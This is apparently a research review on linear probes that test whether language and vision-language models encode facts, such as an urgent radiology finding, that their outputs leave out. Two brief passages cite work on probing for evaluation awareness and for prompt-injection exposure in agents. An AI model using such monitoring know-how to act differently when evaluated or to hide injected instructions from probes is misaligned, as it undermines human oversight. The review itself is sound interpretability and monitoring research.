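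Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found that hidden states also preserve information about correct continuations the model didn't produce. Instead of training a probe, they compressed the states into discrete codes and counted how often the codes occurred together. If a model reports a nodule but not the pneumothorax, a trace of the pneumothorax in its hidden states could be information about an alternative report, with no influence on the one it wrote.

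A higher probe score does not mean that a fact matters more to the model. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) could identify the speaker from a speech model's hidden states with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but they warn that these numbers do not show which one shapes the states more. A probe may also respond to something merely correlated with its target. For example, a probe for part of speech may succeed by identifying the word rather than by detecting its part of speech directly.

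Their alternative is to predict the hidden state from a list of features, then remove one feature and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. For the pneumothorax, the features could be the words of the description and a label for urgency. If removing the label made no difference, an accurate urgency probe might be detecting only the words. Even if removing it made the prediction worse, that wouldn't show that the model uses the urgency judgement. Showing that requires an intervention such as activation patching.

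### When the fact is already in the prompt

Many probing studies look for something the input doesn't state, such as whether the model's answer will be correct. But the prompt does mention a finding that the model leaves out of its answer, so detecting the word "pneumothorax" in the hidden states shows little more than that the model received its input.

With enough labelled examples, a probe can learn to detect a particular earlier word even from the hidden states of an untrained model. The model's lookup table gives each token its own random vector, and its random attention layers mix some of every earlier vector into the later positions. The last position therefore carries a faint trace of each word before it.

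Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured a similar effect. They gave OLMo 3 32B, an open model with published training checkpoints, a list of nine sentences and added an artificial vector to the hidden states of one of them. They then used a linear probe at the end of the prompt to identify the altered sentence, where chance accuracy was 11.1%. Before the model had any training, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, against 11.3% with shuffled labels. In a separate test on random networks, with a stronger disturbance, a trace was still readable 256 tokens after the list.

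The added vector was four times as long as a typical hidden state, a much bigger disturbance than one extra word, so the percentages don't carry over to a radiology text. The study also shows that a gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's can be misleading. Early in training, the probe identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time while the model's own answers were at chance, but a model with so little training was probably not withholding an answer it knew.

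Besides a comparison with an untrained model, a probe study needs one with classifiers that use only the text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* recommends reporting a text-only classifier beside every probe, after finding that its safety probes clearly outperformed such classifiers on one dataset but barely did so on another. Even the length of a text can be informative. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted with an AUC of 0.88 whether a model's code would pass its tests, but prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.66. If the texts with a pneumothorax are one sentence longer than the others, a probe can use that difference in length.

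A more informative target is something the model has to work out, rather than something stated in its input. For example, "this finding is urgent" is a good target if the description never uses "urgent" or an equivalent. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) found that this distinction also matters for what models can report. When asked directly, models gave reliable values only for problem features they could read off with little computation. Probes recovered the features with lower error than the models' answers, and the advantage was greatest for features that required more computation.

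Villuri and colleagues used a task with known answers to try several checks for whether a model has computed a judgement or only carried forward information about the words in its input. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, sets of premises, each with a candidate conclusion. Half the conclusions were invalid, each because of a single edit. Probes for validity scored at most 0.60 through layer 4, but about 0.95 by layer 16. A classifier based on word overlap reached only 0.76.

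A late rise in probe accuracy suggests that the model forms the judgement in its middle layers. At the end of the prompt, the rise could also occur because attention needs some layers to bring any information there. A second probe for plain wording at the same position helps distinguish these explanations. If "the description mentions air" is readable at layer 5 and "this is urgent" only at layer 15, the delay is unlikely to come from moving information to that position.

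A harsher check was to remove the premises, so that the conclusion could not be judged by logic. The probe still scored 0.82, compared with 0.96 with the premises, apparently because negated sentences look implausible whatever the premises. The score fell much further, from 0.92 to 0.59, for conclusions that swapped the roles of two things but kept the same words. In those cases, the probe was detecting something that depended on the premises.

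### A probe design for the nodule and the pneumothorax

These lessons suggest an experiment on Shin's scenarios. Each of the eight urgent findings needs a non-urgent counterpart in nearly the same words. For example, one version could describe a left pneumothorax that was small yesterday and is large today, and the other could describe one that was large yesterday and is small today. A radiologist should confirm that only one finding in each pair is an emergency. Combining these 16 findings with eight nodule descriptions makes 128 texts. The model receives each text twice, once with a request for a detailed work-up of the nodule and once with a request for all significant findings.

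The researcher records the hidden state at the last token before the report and trains the probe on seven findings under the open instruction, which gives 112 examples. The researcher then tests the probe on the eighth finding under the narrow instruction, using 8 urgent and 8 calm texts, and repeats the procedure until each finding has been the test case once. As the reportability control requires, the researcher excludes findings that the model fails to report under the open instruction.

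Three further scores make the result interpretable. One tests the probe on the eighth finding under the open instruction. Another comes from a new probe trained on the seven findings under the narrow instruction. The last is from a classifier that sees only the text. The AUC values below are invented to show what different outcomes would mean:

| Open run | Narrow run | Narrow run, retrained probe | Text only | Interpretation |
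|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.60 | Urgency is decodable in the narrow run too |
| 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.60 | Urgency is decodable, but in a different form |
| 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.60 | No linearly readable judgement at this layer and position |
| 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 | The probe doesn't work, so the narrow run tells us nothing |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 | The wording gives the answer away |

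If urgency is decodable in the narrow run, the judgement has reached the point where the report begins, so poor encoding or failed routing can't easily explain the omission. The finding must then be dropped at some later step. The same probe scores give a rough estimate of the verbalisation gap. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model omits the urgent finding in 50 of the 64 urgent texts. With its threshold set to flag only 3 of the 64 calm texts, the probe flags 45 of the 50 omissions. In about 70% of the urgent texts (45 of 64), then, the probe detects an emergency that the report leaves out.

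The retrained probe matters because the instruction can change how a model encodes the same thing. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested directions that supposedly show whether a model registers that it is being evaluated. Such a direction is the difference between the average hidden states for two kinds of prompt. Noël kept the task text identical and varied only the wording around it. Directions built from different tasks with the same wording had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. With different wordings, the similarity fell to 0.37. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that instructions also changed how well probes for true statements transferred between tasks, sometimes for the better.

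A probe trained under the open instruction could also learn to detect the model's preparation to write about the emergency instead of its recognition of the emergency. Such a probe would fail in the narrow run even if the model had recognised the emergency. The retrained probe avoids this problem if the researcher leaves out the narrow runs in which the model reports the finding anyway.

AUC is a better measure of the transfer than accuracy because the narrow instruction may lower all the scores by a similar amount. They would then all fall below the old threshold, even though urgent texts would still rank above calm ones.

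If both probes fail, the model may never have judged the finding, may hold the judgement non-linearly or at another position, or may have formed it in earlier layers and discarded it later. Two studies of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, support the last possibility. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) found that later layers tend to keep meaning related to the answer labels and filter out the rest, and *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) describes a similar removal. Probing every layer would show whether urgency appears midway and then fades. If the description comes before the instruction, probing at the end of the description would show whether the model had made the judgement before it reached the instruction.

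Eight findings are too few for a precise estimate because each counts as roughly one observation. Forty would be better, and a program can assemble the texts once someone has written the sentences.

Nobody appears to have published a study that gives a model a narrow instruction and probes its hidden states for a finding that its report leaves out, though a longer search might turn one up. In related work, *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trains linear probes, at the point where the reply begins, to detect instructions that an attacker has planted in an AI agent's input. The user didn't ask about those instructions either, but they are commands to the model, not facts it should have passed on. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) is closer to the design above because it keeps a robot's view of a scene fixed and switches the instruction.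 But its probes look for the object that the instruction names, and an omission study would need to look for the other objects.

### When the model's own answer beats the probe

Two recent studies compared probes with what models say when asked, and got opposite results.

*Structured but Silent* (October 2026) classified user requests to an AI agent on three scales: whether they need outside information, whether they need any processing, and whether they change something in the world. The probes trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while the models received written definitions and four examples and had to state the classification themselves. Across four open models, the probes were correct on all three scales for 92.5 to 94.8% of 920 test requests, compared with 54 to 69% for the models' stated answers.

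The study also trained classifiers on the text alone, using counts of words and short phrases. These reached 83 to 86%, also well above the models' own answers. Much of the gap may therefore come from the 1,600 training examples, from which any classifier could learn how the researchers assign labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 18 points on the need for outside information, where the definition takes some interpretation, but only about 1 point on changes to the world, where a simple rule about verbs determines the label.

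Still, on 220 requests with misleading wording, the Llama probes got all three scales right 60% of the time, compared with 39% for the best text classifier. One such request mentioned a report called "Current Stock", which suggests a live database, but the same sentence gave the requested number. So the hidden states do contain information beyond the wording, but the 26-point gap between Llama's probes and its answers is a poor measure of how much the model registers without reporting.

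In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (September 2026), Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid five ingredients in recipes, including garlic, soy sauce and sugar. Agarwal then used probes to predict from the prompt alone which of the five a recipe would leave out. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time. When asked which ingredients it would use, the model predicted its own recipes with 87.8% accuracy.

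Always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient is right 77.4% of the time, so the best probe added only 6.4 points. Nearly all of that gain came from soy sauce and sugar, whose use depends heavily on the dish. A Scandinavian salmon recipe has no soy sauce even without a ban, and Agarwal accepts that the probe may have detected the cuisine rather than the ban.

Another reason to suspect this is that the recipes used to label the probe's data left out garlic only 19% of the time. Agarwal reports that training raised the share of ingredient lists free of all five banned ingredients from 4% to about 90%, with similar results for full recipes. A model that avoids all five in 90% of recipes must avoid garlic at least that often, so the recipes used for labeling probably came from a model that mostly ignored the ban.

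Self-report also depended on the question. When Agarwal asked for a list of the ingredients the model would avoid, the trained models named on average fewer than 0.2 of the five. The probe looked weak compared with the answers to a more natural question, but it might have looked impressive compared with these lists.

The difference in what each study asked for helps explain their opposite results. Agarwal's models had to predict what they would do, which is almost the same task as doing it, while the models in *Structured but Silent* had to apply somebody else's categories. In Shin's scenarios, the open instruction is easy for the models, which report the emergency almost every time, so a probe could hardly do better. A probe is useful in the narrow run, where the model writes about the nodule but not the pneumothorax.

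## Is the unreported information hidden, or already in the output probabilities?

With greedy decoding, a report about a nodule reads the same whether "Additionally" had a 20% chance of starting a sentence about the pneumothorax or no chance. Anyone who can see the output probabilities could tell the difference without a probe.

The claim that models "know more than they show" is more interesting if a probe is more accurate than the model's output probabilities, not just its text. Studies that make this comparison disagree about how much information a probe finds beyond what the output probabilities contain.

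### Signals of error behind wrong answers

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) asked four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters questions from ten datasets and trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was right. The probes worked best on the answer itself, such as the token "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The researchers measured the probes' performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

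On trivia questions, the probe for Mistral 7B Instruct scored 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on output probabilities and 0.74 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The probe's lead varied widely with the model and the task. On the same questions, the probe for Llama 3 8B Instruct led by only 0.83 to 0.79, while on WinoBias, a test of gender bias, the Mistral probe led by 0.92 to 0.59.

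Probes trained on one dataset and tested on another rarely outperformed the output probabilities. The part of the signal that carries over between tasks may therefore be ordinary uncertainty, which is already visible in the logits.

An error signal may also indicate only that the question is hard, without containing the right answer. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a given model would answer correctly. Probes on a different model's hidden states usually did about as well as probes on the model's own, because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. On questions where two models differed, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. Before the answer, such a probe apparently detects mostly what any similar model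 would register about the question.

Another experiment by Orgad and colleagues is harder to explain by question difficulty. They sampled 30 answers to each question and picked the one with the highest probe score. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases where the model usually gave a wrong answer but sometimes the right one, or was split between the two. All 30 answers belong to the same question, so its difficulty can't explain why the probe scored some higher than others.

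### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this idea into a definition. Take a question *q*, a set *A* of correct answers (including different wordings) and a set *W* of plausible wrong ones. Let *S* be any score that a researcher can compute from the model for a question and an answer. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that score, is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

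$$K_q=\frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{w\in W}\mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a)>S(q,w)\right]$$

The symbol **1**[...] equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The full definition averages *K* over different phrasings of the question, but the experiments used one phrasing per question.

A score is external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if it uses hidden states. The model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if some internal score gives a significantly higher average *K* than every external score. Nobody can try every external score, so the study compared a probe with three common ones:

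- the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length
- P(True), the probability that the model labels the answer as correct when a prompt shows it the question and the answer

The questions were about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. For each of about 1,700 questions, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. A larger model from another family judged which answers were correct. The test is hard because the wrong answers are mistakes the model tends to make.

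One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
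| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The answer probability puts "BMW" far ahead, and the model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. P(True) does better but gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score. The probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight pairs. But its score for "Volvo Buses" is below 0.5, so a classifier using that threshold would have labeled all six answers wrong, including the two correct ones.

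Across three models and four types of question, the probe gave a higher *K* than the best external score in all 12 comparisons. The relative gap averaged 40% (a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would be 40%). It was 14% for Llama 3 8B, 48% for Mistral 7B and 57% for Gemma 2 9B. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, with 200 sampled answers per question, the gap was 12.5%.

On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. Some of these cases may be luck, since a random ranking also sometimes puts the correct answer first, especially when there are few distinct wrong answers. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised average accuracy modestly, from 21.2% under greedy decoding to 23.7%, while choosing the most probable answer gave 22.3%.

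### What the training itself contributes

The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions and the output scores received no training. Gekhman and colleagues kept the people and products in the test questions out of the training set. To check whether useful facts could be learned from the text alone, they also trained classifiers on the words of the question and answer. These classifiers scored about 50% on balanced pairs, which is chance, while the probe scored 64%. So the probe had not memorised the answers, though the model may not use the features that the probe learned to detect.

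This problem is larger when the target is a number. *Revealing economic facts*, a Bank of England working paper by Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (October 2025), compares what models write about counties and companies with what a linear regression can estimate from their hidden states. Each prompt was an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, such as one about the population of Orange County in 2019. For familiar statistics like population, the text was at least as accurate as the regression. For rarer ones, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the regression was much more accurate, and a few dozen labelled examples were usually enough to train it.

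The model's hidden states may encode that a county is rural, poor and hard hit by unemployment, and the regression may learn to combine these features into an estimate of the overdue mortgage rate that the model itself never made. Consistent with this, when Buckmann and colleagues applied a regression trained on other statistics to a new one, it usually failed to beat the model's text answers.

They then added the language model's own written estimates to the training data as rough labels for the new statistic. Trained without any true values for that statistic, the regression now beat the written estimates by 7.2 percentage points on average. The estimates must therefore have contained much of the right pattern, along with errors that the training averaged out. But the study compares the regression with the number the model writes, and a fairer comparison would use a probability-weighted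 average of the numbers it might have written.

The same doubt applies to a probe for urgency, which could learn to infer urgency by combining "air around the lung", "shifted windpipe" and "falling blood pressure", even if the model itself never made that inference.

### A correct verdict behind a constant YES

Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. They asked Qwen3-0.6B to answer YES if a conclusion followed from its premises and NO if it didn't. It answered YES to all 1,200 items. Half were valid, so its accuracy was 50%, and its answers contained no information about validity.

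In the model's output, the logit of YES minus the logit of NO was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.887. A probe on the hidden states reached an AUC of 0.964, about 0.08 higher than the output logits alone.

The margin and the probe are more alike than they may seem. Each logit is the final hidden state *h* times one row of the unembedding matrix, so the margin is also a weighted sum:

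$$m=z_{\text{YES}}-z_{\text{NO}}=(u_{\text{YES}}-u_{\text{NO}})\cdot h$$

Here *u* is each token's row. These rows are fixed, unlike a probe's weights. If the model can only answer YES or NO, greedy decoding picks YES whenever *m* is above zero. This readout can fail because its weights miss the relevant information or because zero is the wrong threshold.

In this case the line was the main problem. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. A small example with invented numbers shows the effect:

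| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with the line at 0 | Answer with the line at 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 5.9 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 5.5 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 4.7 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 4.9 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 3.5 | YES | NO |
| Invalid | 3.1 | YES | NO |

The margins average 4.6, with a standard deviation of about 1. In eight of the nine pairs of a valid and an invalid conclusion, the valid one has the higher margin, which gives an AUC of 0.89. With the threshold at zero, the model still answers YES every time and gets three of the six right. Even for the last conclusion, YES is about 22 times as probable as NO. Moving the threshold to 4.6 makes five of the six answers correct without changing the ranking.

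Villuri and colleagues did the same with the real margins, fitting only the threshold and testing it on held-out logical structures, as they had with the probes. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. The fitted threshold was about 2.93, so the best rule was to read the output as NO unless YES was at least 19 times as probable.

Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well without labels, but only because the researchers knew that half the conclusions were valid. A hospital doesn't know in advance what share of its scans contain an emergency. The threshold also carried over only partly to differently worded prompts, where accuracy ranged from 63% to 83%.

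Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the fitted threshold. They moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and raised accuracy to 81.9%, while the AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples had mainly shifted the model's tendency to answer YES, though a user who saw the improvement might conclude that they had taught it logic. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy further, to 90.2%, so reasoning probably does more than move the threshold.

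To test whether the offset explains behaviour more generally, the researchers varied the wording, option order and answer labels across five models. In the 90 configurations with meaningful labels such as YES and NO, accuracy fell as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93). Arbitrary labels produced a different failure. When "B" meant that the conclusion followed and "A" that it didn't, the margin of a 4-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.03 under one option order. The margin separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but in the wrong direction, so changing the threshold could not fix the problem.

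### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers reveal nothing, a comparison of the margin with a probe can separate three explanations:

| State of the information | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | What could recover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A different threshold |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the hidden states |
| Absent | Low | Low | Nothing that only reads the model |

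"Absent" here means only that no linear probe finds the information. The states can also occur together. For example, the 0.6B model's logic verdicts were mostly miscalibrated, with a small concealed remainder.

A maze task tested whether the method would find a verdict where there was none. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes several moves, such as three units left and two up, and the prompt includes a proposed final position. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of steps, so the position alone does not reveal that it is false. A probe given only the proposed position scored exactly 0.500.

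The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the margin reached 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost no information to recover. For paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

The claim that most of the information is already in the logits holds less well for the short paths. The margin captured about 83% of the probe's advantage over guessing in the logic task (0.387 out of 0.464), but only about 43% on the short paths (0.087 out of 0.204). The readout may work less well when the model has only partly solved the problem, and the same could be true when it registers a finding only weakly.

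For logic, the gap shrank in larger models of the same family:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Its margin between YES and NO still indicated the verdict in those cases.

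The probe's lead over the margin fell to about 0.01, partly because neither score can rise above 1. At 8B, the margin put 2.0% of pairs in the wrong order and the probe 1.1%. Using the probe instead of the margin therefore still reduced ranking errors by nearly half, compared with about two-thirds at 0.6B. On the 82 items that the 4B model answered incorrectly, the probe was correct 63.4% of the time.

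### Does the threshold explain the earlier findings?

A misplaced threshold can't produce the 40% gap, because *K* compares answers to the same question and adding a constant to all their scores doesn't change it. Gekhman and colleagues also compared the probe with output probabilities as well as the text. Most of the information is in the logits when models check short logical arguments, but this may not be true when they recall an obscure record label.

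The choice of output score could still account for some of the gap. P(True), the best external score in every comparison, asked the model to choose between "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. Letter labels like these reversed the margin in some of the logic tests, so asking for YES or NO might have ranked the answers better. The gap was also much smaller for Llama, where P(True) did well, which suggests that the size of the "hidden knowledge" gap depends heavily on how well the output question works.

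Written answers raise another difficulty, because simple features of the text can rival the probes. Villuri and colleagues found this when small models wrote out their own conclusions. At 4B parameters, with two stronger models labelling the answers, the text features reached an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probes. The small models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. Even before the model had written anything, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe on new structures.

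This is a serious problem for probes of long answers, but less so for the Volvo question, where "BMW Group" looks as complete an answer as "Volvo Buses". The text-only classifiers scored at chance, which supports that. A probe on a finished nodule report could use the report's length or closing words to detect an omission, which is another reason to probe before the report begins.

The logic study tested only models with at most 8 billion parameters, on synthetic English tasks with one-word answers. Frontier models are much larger, and people ask them for whole reports. The study shows that a model's answers can be useless while its output scores are informative, but it gives no reason to expect an offset of 4.6 standard deviations in a radiology report.

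### Separate directions for knowing and saying

Even when no single pair of tokens represents the decision, researchers can look for it in the hidden states. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained one probe to find the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. They then adjusted the hidden states so that the two probes agreed, which improved accuracy on six benchmarks where the gap between the probes was large.

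Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, applied a similar approach to unsolvable mathematics problems. One problem asks how many licence plates can start with two different letters, and then requires the two letters to be the same. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1170 despite the contradiction. A probe for whether the problem was unsolvable gave +0.72, indicating that it was. A second probe, for whether the response would call it unsolvable, gave −2.59.

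The researchers ran 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants through seven models. They trained the knowledge probe on the true status of each problem and the verbalisation probe on a judge's reading of what the model wrote. On new problems, the knowledge probe reached AUCs of 0.66 to 0.87 and the verbalisation probe reached 0.83 to 0.94. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions ranged from 0.26 to 0.65.

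The directions are therefore different but far from independent. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.02. Some difference is unavoidable because the probes learned from different labels. The hidden states came from the text the model was generating, so the verbalisation probe may partly have detected a verdict the model had already written. In the reasoning models, this probe was weak at the start of the reasoning and improved as the text went on, which fits that explanation. The knowledge probe was above chance from the beginning.

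The effect of the prompt is more relevant to omissions. When Xiros and colleagues told the models that a problem was probably unsolvable, the verbalisation probe's prediction changed in 39 to 64% of cases and the knowledge probe's in 15 to 30%. The problems stayed the same, so an ideal knowledge probe's predictions would not have changed, but the instruction had more effect on what the models were going to write than on what they knew. A narrow instruction might likewise leave a model's recognition of a pneumothorax mostly intact but suppress its preparation to mention it.

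It is less clear whether these directions control the answer. Pushing the hidden states along them made Qwen models identify more unsolvable problems, but had no measurable effect on what Llama and Gemma wrote. At high strength, it also made Qwen3-4B reject 60 to 80% of the solvable problems when no safeguard limited the push to states where the knowledge probe gave a positive result.

### Other facts in the same logits

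In the logic task, the fact of interest was the answer to the question. An omitted finding is something else in the same input, and Fedzechkina and colleagues tested a case closer to that. They showed three vision-language models a photograph, asked whether it contained a certain object, and told them to reply in one word. They then trained probes to detect whether the photograph also contained a person, which the question had not mentioned.

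For Qwen3-VL-8B, these were the results when the probe had access to different parts of the model's computation just before the answer:

| Information available to the probe | Accuracy at detecting the person |
|---|---|
| Best layer of hidden states | 94% |
| Logits of the two main answers, yes and no | 50% |
| About 70 of the highest logits | 73% |
| Several hundred of the highest logits | 92% |

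(The accuracy gives equal weight to photographs with and without a person, so 50% is chance.)

The two logits that decide the answer contain nothing a probe could use to detect a person, as they should, because a person's presence shouldn't affect whether the photograph shows a bicycle. But the logits of other tokens do contain that information. The vocabulary has far more tokens than the final hidden state has dimensions, so the full set of logits normally preserves everything in that state. A probe needs surprisingly few of these logits.

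A researcher can therefore find the person by examining enough other logits, but not from the yes-no margin alone. Users of many commercial models can see at most the 20 highest logits for each token. With that restriction, accuracy fell to 58%, which is still above chance but of little use for detecting an omission in a single case.

The probe can combine tiny differences among hundreds of improbable tokens, none of which greedy decoding would pick, so the result doesn't mean the model was close to mentioning the person. To find out whether a model nearly reported something, a researcher has to look at the probabilities of the tokens that would begin the report.

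### Measuring a near-mention in free text

A nodule report has no YES-NO margin for the pneumothorax. The nearest equivalent is the probability that the model begins a sentence about it. The simplest test is to sample many reports on the same description and count how many mention the pneumothorax. If the model had a 2% chance of turning to it at each of twelve sentence breaks, about 22% of sampled reports would mention it, while greedy decoding would produce a single report without it. This test also works with a closed model, but the Volvo example shows that even 1,000 samples can miss an answer that a probe ranks first.

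With an open model, the researcher can score a sentence the model never wrote, as Gekhman and colleagues did with missing answers. The urgent and calm versions of each finding are useful here. After the same nodule paragraph *r*, the researcher adds a fixed sentence *s*, such as "There is also a finding that needs urgent attention", and compares its probability for the two descriptions:

$$\Delta=\log P(s\mid x_{\text{urgent}},r)-\log P(s\mid x_{\text{calm}},r)$$

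A value of 2 means that the sentence is about seven times as probable after the urgent description, even if both probabilities are tiny. Using the same sentence in both cases removes the effect of its length, and using nearly identical descriptions removes most of the effect of the sentence repeating words from the prompt. A single sentence may still match the model's own style poorly, so the researcher should average over several wordings and places in the report.

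The three explanations from the logic task then apply to the omission. If both the probe and the sentence probabilities separate urgent from calm findings, the judgement reaches the output, but the tokens that would state it are less probable than those that continue or end the nodule report. Lowering the score of the end marker might lead the model to state the judgement, but would also produce longer reports about everything else. If only the probe separates them, the judgement is probably not reaching the places where the model could mention it. If neither does, the model may not have made the judgement during the narrow run.

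A follow-up question is easier to score. After the nodule report, the researcher asks whether the description contains another finding that needs urgent attention, and measures the margin between the probabilities of YES and NO. This resembles P(True). Since a model may answer YES to everything, the researcher checks whether the margin is higher for urgent findings than for non-urgent ones.

The model may answer the follow-up correctly by rereading the description, whereas the sentence probability comes from the narrow run. If the model answers the follow-up correctly and the sentence probability is the same for urgent and calm findings, the model could have reported the emergency, but that probability provides no evidence that it was about to.

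## Do vision-language models encode things they leave out?

A written description of a scan may contain the word "pneumothorax". Given only a chest X-ray, the model has to infer the pneumothorax from pixel brightness, by identifying a thin line near the ribs as the edge of a collapsed lung, so a probe that detects it has probably found the result of some computation.

Images have a second advantage in models that process them before the question. The hidden states of the visual tokens can't depend on the question, so an experimenter who probes them can't confuse recognising a finding with preparing to mention it. This holds only if nothing before the image, including the system prompt, mentions the task.

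A probe with enough training could still do some of the visual recognition itself. Comparing it with a probe on an untrained vision encoder is therefore as useful as making the same comparison with an untrained language model.

Most of the research on images measures wrong answers to direct questions, such as the colour of a traffic light, whereas the nodule report leaves out something nobody asked about. These failures may have different causes. To give a wrong answer, a model has to score it above the right one in the final logits, but it can omit a finding just by writing about something else.

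### Missing evidence and unused evidence

Veikherman and colleagues call a wrong answer a *representation failure* if the model never encoded the visual evidence for the right one, and a *utilisation failure* if it encoded the evidence but didn't use it successfully. To estimate the share of each, they asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 everyday photographs, and listed the possible answers in the prompt. All the errors were wrong answers to direct questions.

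The VELens probe uses the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's unembedding matrix to its hidden states. VELens does this for every visual token at every layer, producing a ranking of the model's whole vocabulary at each patch of the image.

Suppose the object is a yellow car. At each patch, VELens takes the best rank of four spellings of "yellow" (with and without a capital letter or a leading space) and computes the share of competing colour words that rank below it:

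$$s_l(k)=\frac{1}{|T^-|}\sum_{u\in T^-}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{rank}_l(k,u)>r_l(k)\right]$$

Here *k* is the visual token, *l* is the layer, *r* is the best rank of "yellow" and *T*⁻ is the set of competitors. With 11 colours, there are 40 competing tokens. If "yellow" ranks 300th at some patch and 34 of the 40 rank lower, the score is 0.85. "Yellow" can score highly by ranking ahead of most other colours, even if it isn't near the top of the vocabulary.

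VELens averages these scores over the patches inside the object's marked region, and a logistic regression uses the averages from all layers to predict whether the attribute is present. A second probe checks for the object itself. An error counts as a utilisation failure only if the probes find evidence of both the attribute and the object.

On test photographs, the best combination of the two reached an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. The object half of this combination measures whether the word "car" in the question draws more attention to patches inside the marked region than to patches outside it. This is closer to testing whether the model uses information than whether it encodes it. But the object half separated inside from outside almost perfectly, so the attribute half decides most cases.

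By this method, 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's were utilisation failures. However, the right answer can score highly even when the wrong one ranks above it. If a traffic light is red and only "green" ranks above "red" among eleven colours, "red" still scores 0.9. In that case, the hidden states may have supported the wrong answer more strongly, and the model may have used them as usual.

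### How firm are the bounds?

Since any probe makes mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower and an upper bound on the true rate of utilisation failures, μ. They made one version of each photograph with everything except the object blurred, which should make the evidence easier to find, and another with moderate random noise added to the object, which should make the evidence harder to find.

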